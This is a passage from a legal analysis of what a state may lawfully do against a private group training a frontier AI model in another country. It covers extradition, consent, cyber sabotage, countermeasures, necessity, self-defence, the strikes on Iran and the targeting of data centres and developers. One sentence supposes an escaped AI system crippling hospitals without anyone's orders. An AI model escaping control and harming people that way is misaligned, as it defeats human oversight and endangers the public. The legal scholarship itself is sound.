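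| Citizen of B who stays in B | No arrest without B's help | No arrest without B's help | No arrest without B's help |

The treaty makes the most difference at C's airport. With a universal crime, C could let the traveller go to avoid a quarrel with B, but under the treaty that would break a promise to A. The treaty would also be easier to apply, because C's prosecutors would have to prove the size of a training run rather than the likelihood of human extinction. They would still need evidence from the warehouse, though some might be on the traveller's laptop.

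B could object that it never agreed to the treaty. Lawyers disagree about whether members may try a non-member's citizen for something done entirely in the non-member's territory. The objection would be strongest if B's own law allowed the training. A and C would have a better case against the six citizens of A.

The date of the training would also matter. After police in London arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet in 1998 at Spain's request, the House of Lords allowed extradition only for torture committed after Britain made torture abroad a crime in 1988. (The government later sent him home because of his health.) Similarly, C could not punish someone for training that finished before its AI law took effect. Members who kept working on a run after that date could be guilty.

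None of the forty has to travel during the five months the group needs to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The threat of arrest would matter more to members who have families abroad or hope to work for a foreign company later. Some might leave the project early, especially if the treaty promised a lighter sentence to anyone who stopped work and handed over the training records. Others might decide that they could never safely leave B, and would depend on its government for protection.

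## Sabotage and armed force on another state's territory

Members of the group who stay in state B are out of reach of foreign courts while B's government protects them. To stop the training run itself, state A must either persuade B to stop it or take action on B's territory. The legal tests become stricter as the intrusion grows. A may do almost anything that B validly permits. If B refuses, A needs a legal excuse for most kinds of interference with the computers, and it may use armed force only in self-defence or with the UN Security Council's authorisation.

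### Police action with B's consent

If B agrees, A's officers could help B's police raid the warehouse. Under Article 20 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state that validly consents to an act cannot complain of it, provided the act stays within the limits of the consent. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, quotes the commission's example that a state's consent to foreign airliners crossing its airspace does not cover military transport planes. Similarly, A's technicians could not erase the model if B had invited them only to inspect the group's computers.

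Two hostage rescues show how much consent matters. In October 1977, West German commandos stormed a hijacked airliner in Mogadishu with the Somali government's permission. Four months later, Egypt sent commandos to Larnaca airport without Cyprus's permission to use force. Cypriot troops opened fire, and 15 Egyptians died.

B's own law still applies to an operation that B has agreed to. B's police would need a lawful reason other than the training itself to enter the building, and A's officers could do only what B's law allowed.

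Even a peaceful arrest needs B's consent. After Israeli agents seized Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960, the Security Council asked Israel to make appropriate reparation. The need for evidence doesn't excuse acting without consent either. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain had swept Albanian waters without permission, partly to collect mines as evidence. The International Court of Justice held that this violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania was responsible for the earlier mine explosions.

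Collecting evidence remotely can cause the same kind of dispute. In 2000, FBI agents used two suspected hackers' passwords to download files from computers in Russia. An American judge allowed the evidence, but Russia opened a criminal case against one of the agents.

### Cyber sabotage short of force

Suppose B refuses to help and A considers interrupting the training run from abroad. A's hackers would probably commit a crime under B's law. Whether A would also break international law depends on the operation's effects and purpose, and on an unresolved dispute about sovereignty.

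Physical damage could make the operation a use of force. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, explains that a cyber operation can count as force if it harms people or property. A growing number of states would also count operations that disable computers or delete data, if the effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. Destroying the chips would therefore be much harder to defend than pausing the run for a week.

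Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, consider less destructive operations in *Attacking Big Data*, a post on Articles of War, a blog of the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy. They ask whether the United States could lawfully interfere with the data that China uses for AI research. They think most such operations would not amount to a use of force, and they find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself.

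Corn and Jensen identify the rule against intervention as the main limit. A state breaks this rule if it coerces another state over a matter the other is entitled to decide for itself. They judge coercion by the intended result, so corrupting data might count if the United States did it to dictate China's actions. They conclude that a carefully limited operation could avoid breaking any rule, although they say they are not advocating one.

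The case that A is intervening in B's affairs is weaker when the target is private, because disrupting a model that belongs to forty private people does not obviously force B's government to do anything. That would change if A kept disrupting computers in B until B's parliament banned frontier training, because a country may normally choose its own AI policy.

But B still has rights over its territory when the target is private. In 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a ship belonging to the environmental group Greenpeace, in Auckland harbour to stop protests against French nuclear tests. The sinking killed a photographer. France and New Zealand asked the UN Secretary-General to settle the dispute, and he ruled that France must apologise to New Zealand and pay it $7 million, even though New Zealand did not own the ship.

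Governments disagree about whether the same principle applies to a cyber operation that causes no physical damage. In 2018 Britain's attorney general said that current law has no separate rule against violating sovereignty by cyber means, so an operation below the level of force would be unlawful only if it broke another rule, such as the ban on intervention. France said in 2019 that another state breaches its sovereignty by attacking French computer systems or causing effects on French territory by digital means. Most governments that have published a view treat sovereignty as a binding rule, though they disagree about how much disruption would violate it.

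Corn and Jensen's conclusion fits the British view much better than the French one. On the British view, A might be able to interrupt the warehouse's training run without breaking international law. On the French view, the interruption would be unlawful unless A had an excuse, most plausibly countermeasures or necessity.

### Countermeasures need a breach by B

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a state takes to make another state stop breaking international law. The forty people's conduct is not attributable to B, so to justify a countermeasure A would have to show that B had broken a duty of its own, most likely the duty of due diligence. B probably does not breach that duty by tolerating an ordinary training run.

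If B had ignored a specific warning about an attack on A's power grid, A would have a better case. The International Law Commission's articles would then require A to do the following:

- call on B to meet its duty, and normally give notice and offer to negotiate (A may skip the notice if it has to act urgently to protect its rights)
- keep its response in proportion to the injury
- choose measures it can reverse, as far as possible
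- respect fundamental human rights, and stop once B complies

These conditions favour pausing the run over destroying the model, and they would rule out cutting power to a whole city to shut down one building. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), a dispute over a joint dam project on the Danube, Hungary had breached a treaty by abandoning its part of the work, and Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting most of the river. The International Court of Justice held that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

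A would also act at its own risk. If a court later found that B's inspectors had investigated properly, B would have committed no breach, and A would owe B compensation even if it had sincerely believed otherwise.

A would find it harder to justify acting against the collective with members in fifteen countries than against the warehouse. A state can justify an act as a countermeasure only against the state that broke its duty. If the group's computers were in five countries and only B had ignored a warning, A could not use this justification for disrupting the computers in the other four.

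Instead of acting against the computers, A could suspend a trade concession or the landing rights of B's airline. In 1978 an arbitral tribunal held that the United States could respond to France's treatment of Pan Am by moving to suspend some Air France flights. This kind of pressure is less likely to start a conflict, and it falls on the government that can order the police into the warehouse. But it might not work before the training run ends.

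### The plea of necessity

Necessity is the only one of these excuses that could apply even if B has done nothing wrong. Under Article 25 of the commission's articles, A would have to show that breaking a rule was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously harm an essential interest of B or of the international community. A also cannot plead necessity if it helped cause the danger, which could be a problem for a government whose companies released the model the group was adapting.

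The commission's commentary gives the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British territorial waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil after other attempts to limit the spill had failed, and no government protested. But the oil was already reaching the coast, so nobody doubted that the danger was real.

Hungary pleaded necessity in the Danube case, arguing that the dams threatened the environment and Budapest's drinking water. The court accepted that a state's natural environment could be an essential interest. It rejected the plea because the dangers were uncertain and not imminent, and because Hungary had other ways to deal with them. But it said that a peril far in the future could count as imminent if it was already certain to happen.

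That remark is the best authority for applying necessity to superintelligence. A government that could prove that a project would inevitably cause a catastrophe would not have to wait until the catastrophe was close. This would be hard to prove, because although the International Law Commission allows for some uncertainty about the future, it requires the evidence available at the time to clearly establish the peril. Researchers do not agree that even the leading companies' work meets that standard, let alone a model as small as the warehouse's.

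A's plea would be more convincing if the threat were specific and urgent. Suppose the group had adapted a downloaded model to break into power stations and planned to use it that night, and B's government was not answering calls. Temporarily disabling the group's computers might then be the only way to protect A's hospitals. If A could protect the hospitals by disconnecting a few control systems from the internet, it would have to do that instead, even if it cost more. A might also have to compensate B for any damage.

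Most lawyers think that necessity cannot excuse armed force. Article 26 rules out the necessity defence for breaches of peremptory norms, which are rules that allow no exceptions beyond their own terms. The ban on aggression is one of these norms.

### Can a private group commit an armed attack?

Bombing the warehouse would be a use of force against B, even though the chips belong to private people. A would therefore need to justify the strike under Article 51 of the UN Charter as self-defence against an armed attack. The International Court of Justice said in the 1986 *Nicaragua* case that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that supplying weapons to rebels, for example, is not an armed attack.

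The court has been reluctant to apply Article 51 to attacks by private groups. In its 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank, it described self-defence as a response to an armed attack by one state against another. Israel had not claimed that a foreign state was responsible for the attacks the wall was meant to stop. But the court also relied on Israel's control of the territory from which the threat came, so lawyers dispute how far the opinion applies elsewhere.

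In *Armed Activities* (2005), Uganda argued that it had sent troops into Congo to defend itself against rebels based there. The court rejected this because the rebels' attacks were not attributable to Congo. It said it did not need to decide whether a state could ever respond with force to large-scale attacks by irregular forces. Two judges, Pieter Kooijmans and Bruno Simma, thought the court should have decided this, and that the answer was yes.

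Governments had already moved towards accepting self-defence against non-state groups. The day after Al-Qaida's attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council recognised the right of self-defence in Resolution 1368 without naming any state as the attacker. Many governments then supported or accepted the American campaign in Afghanistan, although the United States was also fighting the Taliban, who ruled most of the country.

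Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, argues that whether an armed attack has occurred is a question of fact that doesn't depend on who committed it. If a victim state first had to attribute the attack to another state, it would often have no right to defend itself. Tsagourias uses Hamas's attack on Israel of 7 October 2023 as an example. The available information does not show that any state instructed or controlled Hamas, and praise from Iran's president was not enough to attribute the attack to Iran. On this theory, Israel could still defend itself, and self-defence also excuses incidental violations of the sovereignty of the state hosting the armed group.

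Under this theory, A would not have to prove that B controlled the forty people. The theory might even cover an escaped AI system that crippled A's hospitals without anyone's orders, though Tsagourias is writing about human groups. But it would not make a training run an armed attack. Tsagourias allows defensive force against a group that has carried out an armed attack, and the people in the warehouse have not carried one out.

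### When the host is unwilling or unable

Some governments accept self-defence against a private group abroad only if the host state is unwilling or unable to stop the group. Supporters of this doctrine often cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in British Canada. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the ship. The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, later complained that an American militia regiment had stood by while the rebels fired across the river.

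Terranova describes how states responded when the United States and its allies used the doctrine to justify attacking the Islamic State group in Syria from 2014. The table follows a 2016 classification by the lawyers Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks, which also takes account of other conflicts.

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Have openly invoked the doctrine | United States, United Kingdom, Germany, Netherlands, Czech Republic, Canada, Australia, Turkey, Israel, Russia |
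| Have used similar reasoning | Belgium, Iran, South Africa |
| Unclear | France, Denmark, Norway, Portugal, Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, India and others |
| Reject it | Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador, Cuba |

Russia's place in the first row is doubtful. It used the doctrine in 2002 to justify action against Chechen rebels in Georgia, but in 2014 it told the Security Council that operations in Syria needed either Syria's consent or the council's approval. Mexico and Brazil have criticised the doctrine in more recent UN debates. Most of the world's governments are not in the table, so it is difficult to argue that the doctrine has become customary law.

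Critics particularly object that the state using force decides for itself whether the host has failed, and no outside body has to check. Terranova thinks AI will make this worse, because groups will be able to carry out attacks that few governments can stop. She imagines terrorists in one of the world's poorest countries launching a swarm of partly autonomous drones against crowds abroad. The host might have no technology to defeat it, so under the present doctrine the victim state could immediately use force on the host's territory.

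She would therefore drop the word "unable". A host that could not stop the group would keep its protection as long as it accepted help that could reasonably be expected to work. If states would not go that far, she would at least encourage a victim to publish evidence that it could deal with the group better than the host could. This is a sensible change, though it would leave the victim to decide how much help is enough. For example, if a host accepted technicians but refused soldiers, the victim could claim that only soldiers would be enough.

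B is able to close a warehouse, so the dispute would be about its willingness. Under Terranova's version, A would have to offer help before claiming that B was unwilling. In either version, the doctrine applies only to a group that has carried out an armed attack or, in some governments' view, is about to do so. B's refusal to regulate AI does not meet that requirement.

### A training run is not an attack

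Article 51 refers to an attack that "occurs", and some lawyers think a state must wait until one has begun. Others allow a state to act against an imminent attack. They start from the standard that the US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, set in his letters about the *Caroline*, which required the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no moment of deliberation". A few governments and scholars go further and defend preventive force against threats that may develop later.

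The argument for a looser standard of imminence is that a victim of terrorism or weapons of mass destruction may get no warning and may not survive the first attack. Tsagourias's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* (Articles of War, 2025) cites two sets of principles by British-based experts that take account of the attack's scale and probability and whether the victim will have another chance to prevent it. Britain, Australia and the United States have adopted this approach.

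Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, states the test clearly in Articles of War's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). The opponent must be able to attack and irrevocably committed to doing so, and the strike must be the defender's last chance to protect itself effectively. If any of these conditions is not met, the strike is preventive and has no legal basis without the Security Council's approval. The table applies the test to the warehouse and to a hypothetical cult.

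| Target | Committed to attacking? | Capable of it? | Last chance to stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warehouse | No sign of it | Not by training a 2023-scale model | No, B's police could close it on any day |
| A cult that has adapted a model to disable hospitals and set a date | Yes | Yes, if its tests are reliable | Only shortly before the date, and only if B will not act |

The warehouse fails all three parts of the test. More chips alone would not change this, because even with 100,000 H100s and a real prospect of building superintelligence, the group would still have no intention of attacking A.

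People who fear superintelligence expect that its developers may lose control of it by accident. Self-defence is a response to an attack, and an accident is not an attack, even if it kills as many people as a war. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 and spread radiation across Europe, no government claimed that the Soviet Union had attacked it. The operators' carelessness would not have given a neighbouring state the legal right to bomb the power station a year earlier.

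The role of intention in the law on force is less settled than this comparison suggests. Buchan notes that scholars have paid it little attention, because a state that fires a conventional weapon usually means to. One of his examples is an AI-controlled drone that a state sends to kill a terrorist but that kills a civilian by mistake. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice considered whether Iran had aimed its missiles and mines specifically at the United States, which suggests that intention matters to whether there has been an armed attack. Even if intention did not matter, a model in training, unlike Buchan's drone, has not been sent into another country or killed anyone.

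Supporters of early action can reply that if nobody could stop a finished superintelligence, the last chance to act comes during training. Schmitt allows a state more leeway when its existence is at stake. But he applies this to action against a government that has repeatedly threatened another country, and reasons that whoever makes the threats should bear the risk of being misunderstood. That reasoning does not cover the forty people, who have threatened no one.

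It would also be hard to say when the last chance had arrived. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch, because a project can grow more dangerous gradually as its developers add chips. He thinks it fairly likely that China would sabotage or attack American AI projects if it expected a US superintelligence to leave it powerless. A government's fear of that outcome would not make the sabotage or attack lawful.

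In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard propose that if an AI system could reliably foresee a grave attack years ahead and calculate that acting early would do less harm, it could authorise force before the attack was imminent. They call the proposal highly provocative and accept that current law generally does not permit force that early. They compare the system to a chess engine, but chess has fixed rules and every piece is visible. No system has comparable information about a foreign government's plans, or about what a half-trained model will become.

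### Osirak and the strikes on Iran

The nearest precedents for bombing a warehouse full of chips are attacks on nuclear sites, where states have also used force against something that might become dangerous later. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad. Israel said it was defending itself against a future nuclear attack. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid in Resolution 487 as a "clear violation" of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress.

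Osirak therefore supports the opposite of what Yudkowsky concluded when he cited it as a precedent for strikes on data centres. It shows that a state can carry out such a raid without serious punishment, but not that the raid was lawful. The raid's practical benefit is also disputed. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that it pushed Iraq into a larger, secret weapons programme.

In 2007 Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria, and few governments protested. In Articles of War's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill, a professor of military law, argues that this is weak evidence of a new legal rule, because both Israel and Syria kept the matter secret and silence does not show that states believe such a rule exists. Gill finds no right of "forcible counterproliferation", meaning the use of force to stop an opponent from acquiring dangerous weapons.

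The attacks on Iran in June 2025 are the stronger test, because Iran was closer to a nuclear weapon than Iraq had been. In April, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, said that Iran had enough material for a few warheads and was months away from a weapon. On 12 June, the agency's board found that Iran had broken its inspection obligations. But US intelligence had reported in March that Iran was not building a weapon, and American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet on 15 June. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

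Lawyers disagreed about whether this was self-defence.

| Lawyer | View of Israel's attack | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Tsagourias | Lawful | A state need not wait for a nuclear strike that it may not survive |
| Michael Schmitt | Arguable either way | The three-part test can be met only by reading each part generously |
| Terry Gill | Unlawful | Iran was not preparing an attack, and talks were continuing |
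| Marko Milanovic | Almost certainly unlawful | Iran had no nuclear weapon and no attack was imminent |

A petition by international law scholars, published by Völkerrechtsblog, went further and called the Israeli operation aggression. In its letter to the Security Council, Israel described the threat as imminent but, as Just Security noted, did not expressly invoke the right of self-defence. The United States did invoke it, on behalf of both itself and Israel.

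Governments reacted less firmly than they had in 1981. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates condemned Israel's attack, according to another article on Just Security, while France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself. At a Security Council meeting on 22 June, several members, including China, Russia and Pakistan, challenged the legality of the American strikes. The council could not have condemned the strikes as it had condemned the Osirak raid, because the United States would have vetoed a resolution.

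The gap between lawyers and governments widened after the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) reports a broad consensus among international lawyers that the attack was unlawful. Schmitt, who had thought the 2025 attack was arguably justified, saw no similar justification this time. Yet Canada and Australia supported the new attack within hours, and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said it was not the time to lecture allies about the law. Belgium's foreign minister conceded that the attack did not comply with international norms but called it justified for global security.

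These reactions may mean that some governments now tolerate force they know to be illegal, as many did when NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999. The Just Security article also describes a possible return of the old right of self-preservation, which nineteenth-century states invoked to justify almost anything they thought necessary for their survival. Such a right would appeal to a government that feared superintelligence, but also to any government that wanted to attack a neighbour. Belgium's statement does not support this right, because Belgium excused a breach without denying that it had occurred.

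A could not count on the same tolerance, because B has only declined to regulate a warehouse, whereas Iran's government had killed thousands of protesters in January 2026, called for Israel's destruction for decades and armed groups that attacked it. Gill suggests that states sometimes excuse unlawful force if a negotiated settlement was virtually impossible and the attacker did no more than the emergency required. A would not meet the first condition, because B's police could still end the project peacefully.

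The strikes on Iran also made its nuclear material harder to monitor. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) reports that inspectors lost access to the damaged sites and could no longer account for about 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A trained model is far easier to hide than uranium, so a strike could leave A knowing less about the model's location than it did before.

### Where A's lawful options end

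On the original facts, A may act on B's territory only as far as B allows, unless Britain's narrow view of sovereignty is correct and A limits itself to minor disruption of the computers. The table shows how the answer changes if the danger grows, assuming that A has good evidence and has asked B to act.

| Situation | Limited cyber disruption | Armed force |
|---|---|---|
| The group is only training a model | Unlawful for most states that have published a view, arguably lawful on Britain's | Unlawful |
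| B ignores proof that the group is planning to attack A's power grid | Lawful as a countermeasure | Unlawful, because the attack is not yet imminent |
| A deadly attack is about to begin and B refuses to stop it | Lawful as a countermeasure, and perhaps by necessity | Disputed, even among states that accept self-defence against private groups |
| A deadly attack is under way and B refuses to stop it | Lawful | Lawful for supporters of the unwilling-or-unable doctrine, unlawful for its opponents unless B is behind the attack |

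In the last two rows, A would also have to show that force was necessary and proportionate. If disconnecting the warehouse from the internet would stop the attack, A could not bomb it. If the model was already running on thousands of computers elsewhere, destroying the warehouse might not stop the attack, and the strike would then be a punishment, which Article 51 does not allow. A would have to report any use of force in self-defence to the Security Council immediately.

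Scher and colleagues expect that leaders who understood the threat would be willing to order narrow airstrikes as a last resort. But State A could make itself the aggressor by mistake. If it bombed the warehouse because of a training run, present law would allow State B to treat the raid as an armed attack and shoot down A's aircraft. B's allies could help if B asked them to.

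## What and whom a state could lawfully attack

Even if state A had a right of self-defence, the law of armed conflict would limit which objects and people its forces could attack. This body of law is separate from the rules on self-defence and binds aggressors and victims equally. Under it, the warehouse and the forty people inside are civilian unless they become part of someone's military effort, and training a dangerous model does not by itself make them part of one.

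### Which rules govern a raid

Soldiers at war may kill enemy fighters without warning, and may cause some civilian deaths while attacking a military target. Police officers have no such freedom, so A would first have to know whether the rules of war or of policing applied.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the Geneva Conventions, considers any resort to armed force between states an international armed conflict, however brief the fighting and whatever the motive (*How is the term “armed conflict” defined in international humanitarian law?*, 2024). On this view, if A dropped a single bomb on the warehouse without B's consent, it would start an international armed conflict with B, even if it was aiming only at the group.

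Just Security's *Whose Armed Conflict?* gives several reasons for accepting that state A can be in an armed conflict with state B even when A's target in B is private. If the choice of a private target meant that no such conflict existed, B's civilians would lose much of their protection. A's own forces would also lose protection, because B could try a captured pilot for murder. In a conflict between states, B may not prosecute the pilot for lawful acts of war.

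The International Law Association (2010) prefers a higher threshold. Its committee found that even violence between states must be organised and intense before the law of armed conflict displaces the peacetime rules. On that view, one bomb that B did not answer might not start an armed conflict, in which case A would have had no right to kill anyone without warning.

A would not be in an armed conflict with the group itself on either view. That would normally require protracted fighting with an organised armed group, and courts look for features such as a command structure and the ability to plan military operations. The forty people share a code base but have neither of these features. A would therefore have to follow human rights law and the rules of policing in dealing with them, unless its conflict with B gave it wider powers. If B invited A's forces in, there would be no conflict between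 the two states either.

Hacking the computers to pause the training run might also leave A under peacetime rules. The ICRC notes that the law is unsettled on whether a cyber operation that only disables computers can start a conflict.

Governments disagree about how far their human rights duties apply when their forces act abroad. In *Banković v. Belgium* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear a complaint about NATO's bombing of a Belgrade television station, because the victims had not been within the attacking states' jurisdiction. But in *Carter v. Russia* (2021), the court held Russia responsible for poisoning Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer, in London. Killing a chosen developer would resemble the Litvinenko case, while bombing the warehouse would be closer to *Banković*.

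### Is the warehouse a military objective?

In an armed conflict, A's forces could aim only at military objectives. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for an object to qualify. It must make an "effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. The United States, Israel and Iran never joined the protocol, but the same test binds them as customary law.

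The warehouse fails the first condition because no armed force uses it or plans to. An attack gives A a military advantage only if it weakens an opponent's military operations, so making A's people safer by destroying a dangerous model would not be enough. Likewise, a chemical plant beside a city is not a lawful target just because it is dangerous.

| What the warehouse is doing | Is it a military objective for A? |
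|---|---|
| Training a general-purpose model for the group's own use | No |
| Choosing targets for B's army in a war with A | Yes, if destroying it would hinder that army |
| Other work, after training a model that B's army now uses elsewhere | No, unless B's army means to use the site again |
| Civilian work, with a contract to serve B's army next month | Probably, during a war with A |
| Attacking A's power grid on the group's own initiative | Unclear, because lawyers doubt that hacking alone can make a group a party to an armed conflict |

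In the last row, some governments would accept that A had a right to defend itself against such an attack, but the computers behind it might still be civilian objects, which A could not lawfully attack.

Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at the US Military Academy, make a broad case for targeting data centres in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). They argue that a data centre may qualify as a lawful target because of its "purpose", meaning its expected future use, before any army has used it. A military contract could be enough evidence of that purpose, and in some cases so could exceptional computing power.

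The warehouse's 2,000 chips could simulate battles, but so could a university's. If computing power alone made a site a lawful target, almost every large data centre in a country at war would be one. Alcala and Nasu reject any presumption that such sites are targets, and require that a site contribute to an adversary's military action. The warehouse could not meet that requirement, because the forty people have no army.

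A might instead compare the warehouse to Iran's uranium plants. Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann argue in *Beyond the Reactor* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) that those plants were lawful targets if reports of enrichment above 60 per cent were accurate, because power stations usually need only 3 to 5 per cent. But the uranium could have armed a state's military. AI also has no equivalent of the enrichment figure, since a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP could produce a model for writing software or one for planning attacks.

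The timing of military use also matters. The Intercept asked whether an Amazon data centre in Indiana had become a target because it helped to train Claude, which the US military reportedly used in its 2026 strikes on Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, answered that this depends on how the site is being used when it is attacked. Current work on a model used in military operations could make the site a target, but past training would not.

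### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Lawyers had few wartime attacks on data centres to go on until 1 March 2026, when Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates. Iran was fighting the United States and Israel and also attacking Gulf states that host American bases. A drone that struck nearby damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt say in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* that it is unclear whether that drone was aimed at the building.

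The attacks caused fires and power cuts, and the water used to fight the fires did further damage. The attacks also disrupted banking, payment, food-delivery, transport and logistics services (Buzatu, *Bombing Clouds*, 2026). A second part of Amazon's Bahrain network failed in April, which took the whole region offline. In September, Amazon said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups if they had them.

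Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Amazon does sell cloud services to the Pentagon, but Klonowska and Schmitt explain that a contract with the company is not enough to make a building a lawful target. The building itself must serve the military or be intended to. They doubt that the data centers Iran hit handled the most sensitive American operations, since US rules generally require data for such operations to be kept in the United States or on US bases.

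Iranian state television gave a different reason, saying the strikes would "identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. But an attacker must establish a target's role before firing. If doubt remains, the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the object as civilian.

The lawyers reached different conclusions. Klonowska and Schmitt concluded that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no present or planned military use, but that too little information was public to judge definitively. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, an article on the legal blog Opinio Juris, called the strikes likely war crimes. *Clouds of war* (2026), by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, said the central question was whether destroying such a site offers a definite military advantage, but did not judge these strikes.

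None of them found public evidence that an army was using the buildings. That makes the strikes hard to defend, though a war crimes prosecutor would also have to prove what the attackers knew. Iran may have had intelligence it did not publish.

The lawyers also disagree about how backups affect the advantage of destroying a data centre. UNIDIR would ignore copies held elsewhere. Klonowska and Schmitt think copies reduce the advantage but do not remove it, while Alcala and Nasu think they can remove it entirely. Backups matter even more for AI models, because a group can keep a copy on one hard disk. If B's army was running a model in the warehouse and could restart it elsewhere within an hour, bombing the building might achieve very little.

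Like Iran, A would have a duty to verify its target. Both would struggle to do so from outside, and Buzatu notes that cloud systems make this harder by moving work between sites. Iran could at least point to Amazon's military customers, but A could not make that argument against a project that serves no army.

Compensation could differ for the same reason. In 1898, during its war with Spain, the United States cut a British company's telegraph cables in Cuba, and a tribunal later refused the company compensation. Tech Policy Press explains that the company's contracts required it to carry Spanish government messages, which tied it to Spain's military interests. It expects the precedent to defeat most private claims over the 2026 strikes. The precedent would not help A if A destroyed chips that had never served B's government.

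### When a hospital shares the building

Suppose A and B are at war, and B's army rents half the chips in the warehouse to direct its drones. A hospital and a bank keep their records on the other half. The building is now a military objective, but A must still cancel an attack on it if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

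Klonowska and Schmitt describe two views of what counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as wholly military once part of it qualifies as military. The ICRC would still count damage to the building's civilian parts as civilian harm.

| Expected harm | US and Israeli view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction of the hospital's servers | Does not count | Counts |
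| Death of a civilian cleaner in the building | Counts | Counts |
| Death of a patient because doctors lose access to records | Counts, if foreseeable | Counts, if foreseeable |
| Bank customers unable to see their balances for a day | Does not count | Does not count |

Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of data, or of a working computer system, counts as damage in itself. A bank's failure would clearly matter if it had physical consequences, such as people being unable to buy food for weeks.

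The ICRC's view seems better suited to data centres. A hospital's servers are just as useful to patients when an army has rented the next rack, and the hospital may not know the army is there. In practice, though, the two views may often lead to the same result, because the most serious harm is to patients, which counts under both views.

Supporters of a strike might want to weigh the hospital against the survival of humanity. The proportionality rule does not allow this, because it compares civilian harm only with military advantage. Stopping B's drones would count in favour of the attack, but preventing a possible disaster years later would not. (The MIRI draft treaty has its own clause on collateral harm.)

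A must also take all feasible precautions. On the ICRC's view, A would have to cut the army's access to the chips by hacking, or hit only the hall the army used, if it could. A bomb cannot hit only selected servers, and a fire can spread to the rest. Moffet and Travers therefore think attacking a mixed data centre may be indiscriminate even if an army is using it. They add that disabling the software that runs water supplies could breach the separate ban on destroying things civilians need to survive.

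B must also do what is feasible to protect its own civilians from attack, which could mean keeping its army's computing out of buildings that serve hospitals. Klonowska and Schmitt cite South Korea, which built a separate data centre for its military. When North Korea attacked the centre in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. But A could not ignore the patients even if B had failed to protect them.

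### Are the developers lawful targets?

Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Guidance that the ICRC issued in 2009, which Schmitt explains in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), sets three conditions, and an act must meet all of them:

- it is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects
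- the harm follows directly from the act, or from a military operation of which the act is an integral part
- the purpose of the act is to support one side in the conflict and hurt the other

Writing training code in the warehouse meets none of these conditions on the original facts. The ICRC regards scientific research and weapons design as too indirect, unless they are an integral part of a specific military operation. The third condition is even more clearly unmet, because the forty people support no side in any war.

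Lawyers disagree about whether scientists who work on a state's weapons may lawfully be attacked. After Israel killed several Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, Dumont and Budelmann argued that deliberately targeting them was a war crime. Schmitt leaned towards thinking the attacks were lawful, assuming the scientists were important to developing a bomb quickly. The experts the ICRC consulted before 2009 had generally considered scientists protected from attack, but some doubted whether that should hold in extreme cases, such as nuclear experts during the Second World War. The United States takes a broader view of when scientists in key weapons posts become lawful targets.

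Even the broader view would not apply to the warehouse, because it concerns people who build weapons for a state at war. Schmitt himself says that researchers do not become targets just because their work is useful for a weapon. The answer could change if A and B were at war and one of the forty used the model to guide B's missiles during an attack. That person would be taking a direct part in hostilities, but a colleague fixing the cooling system probably would not. UNIDIR leaves open whether helping to run a data centre that an army uses could count as direct participation.

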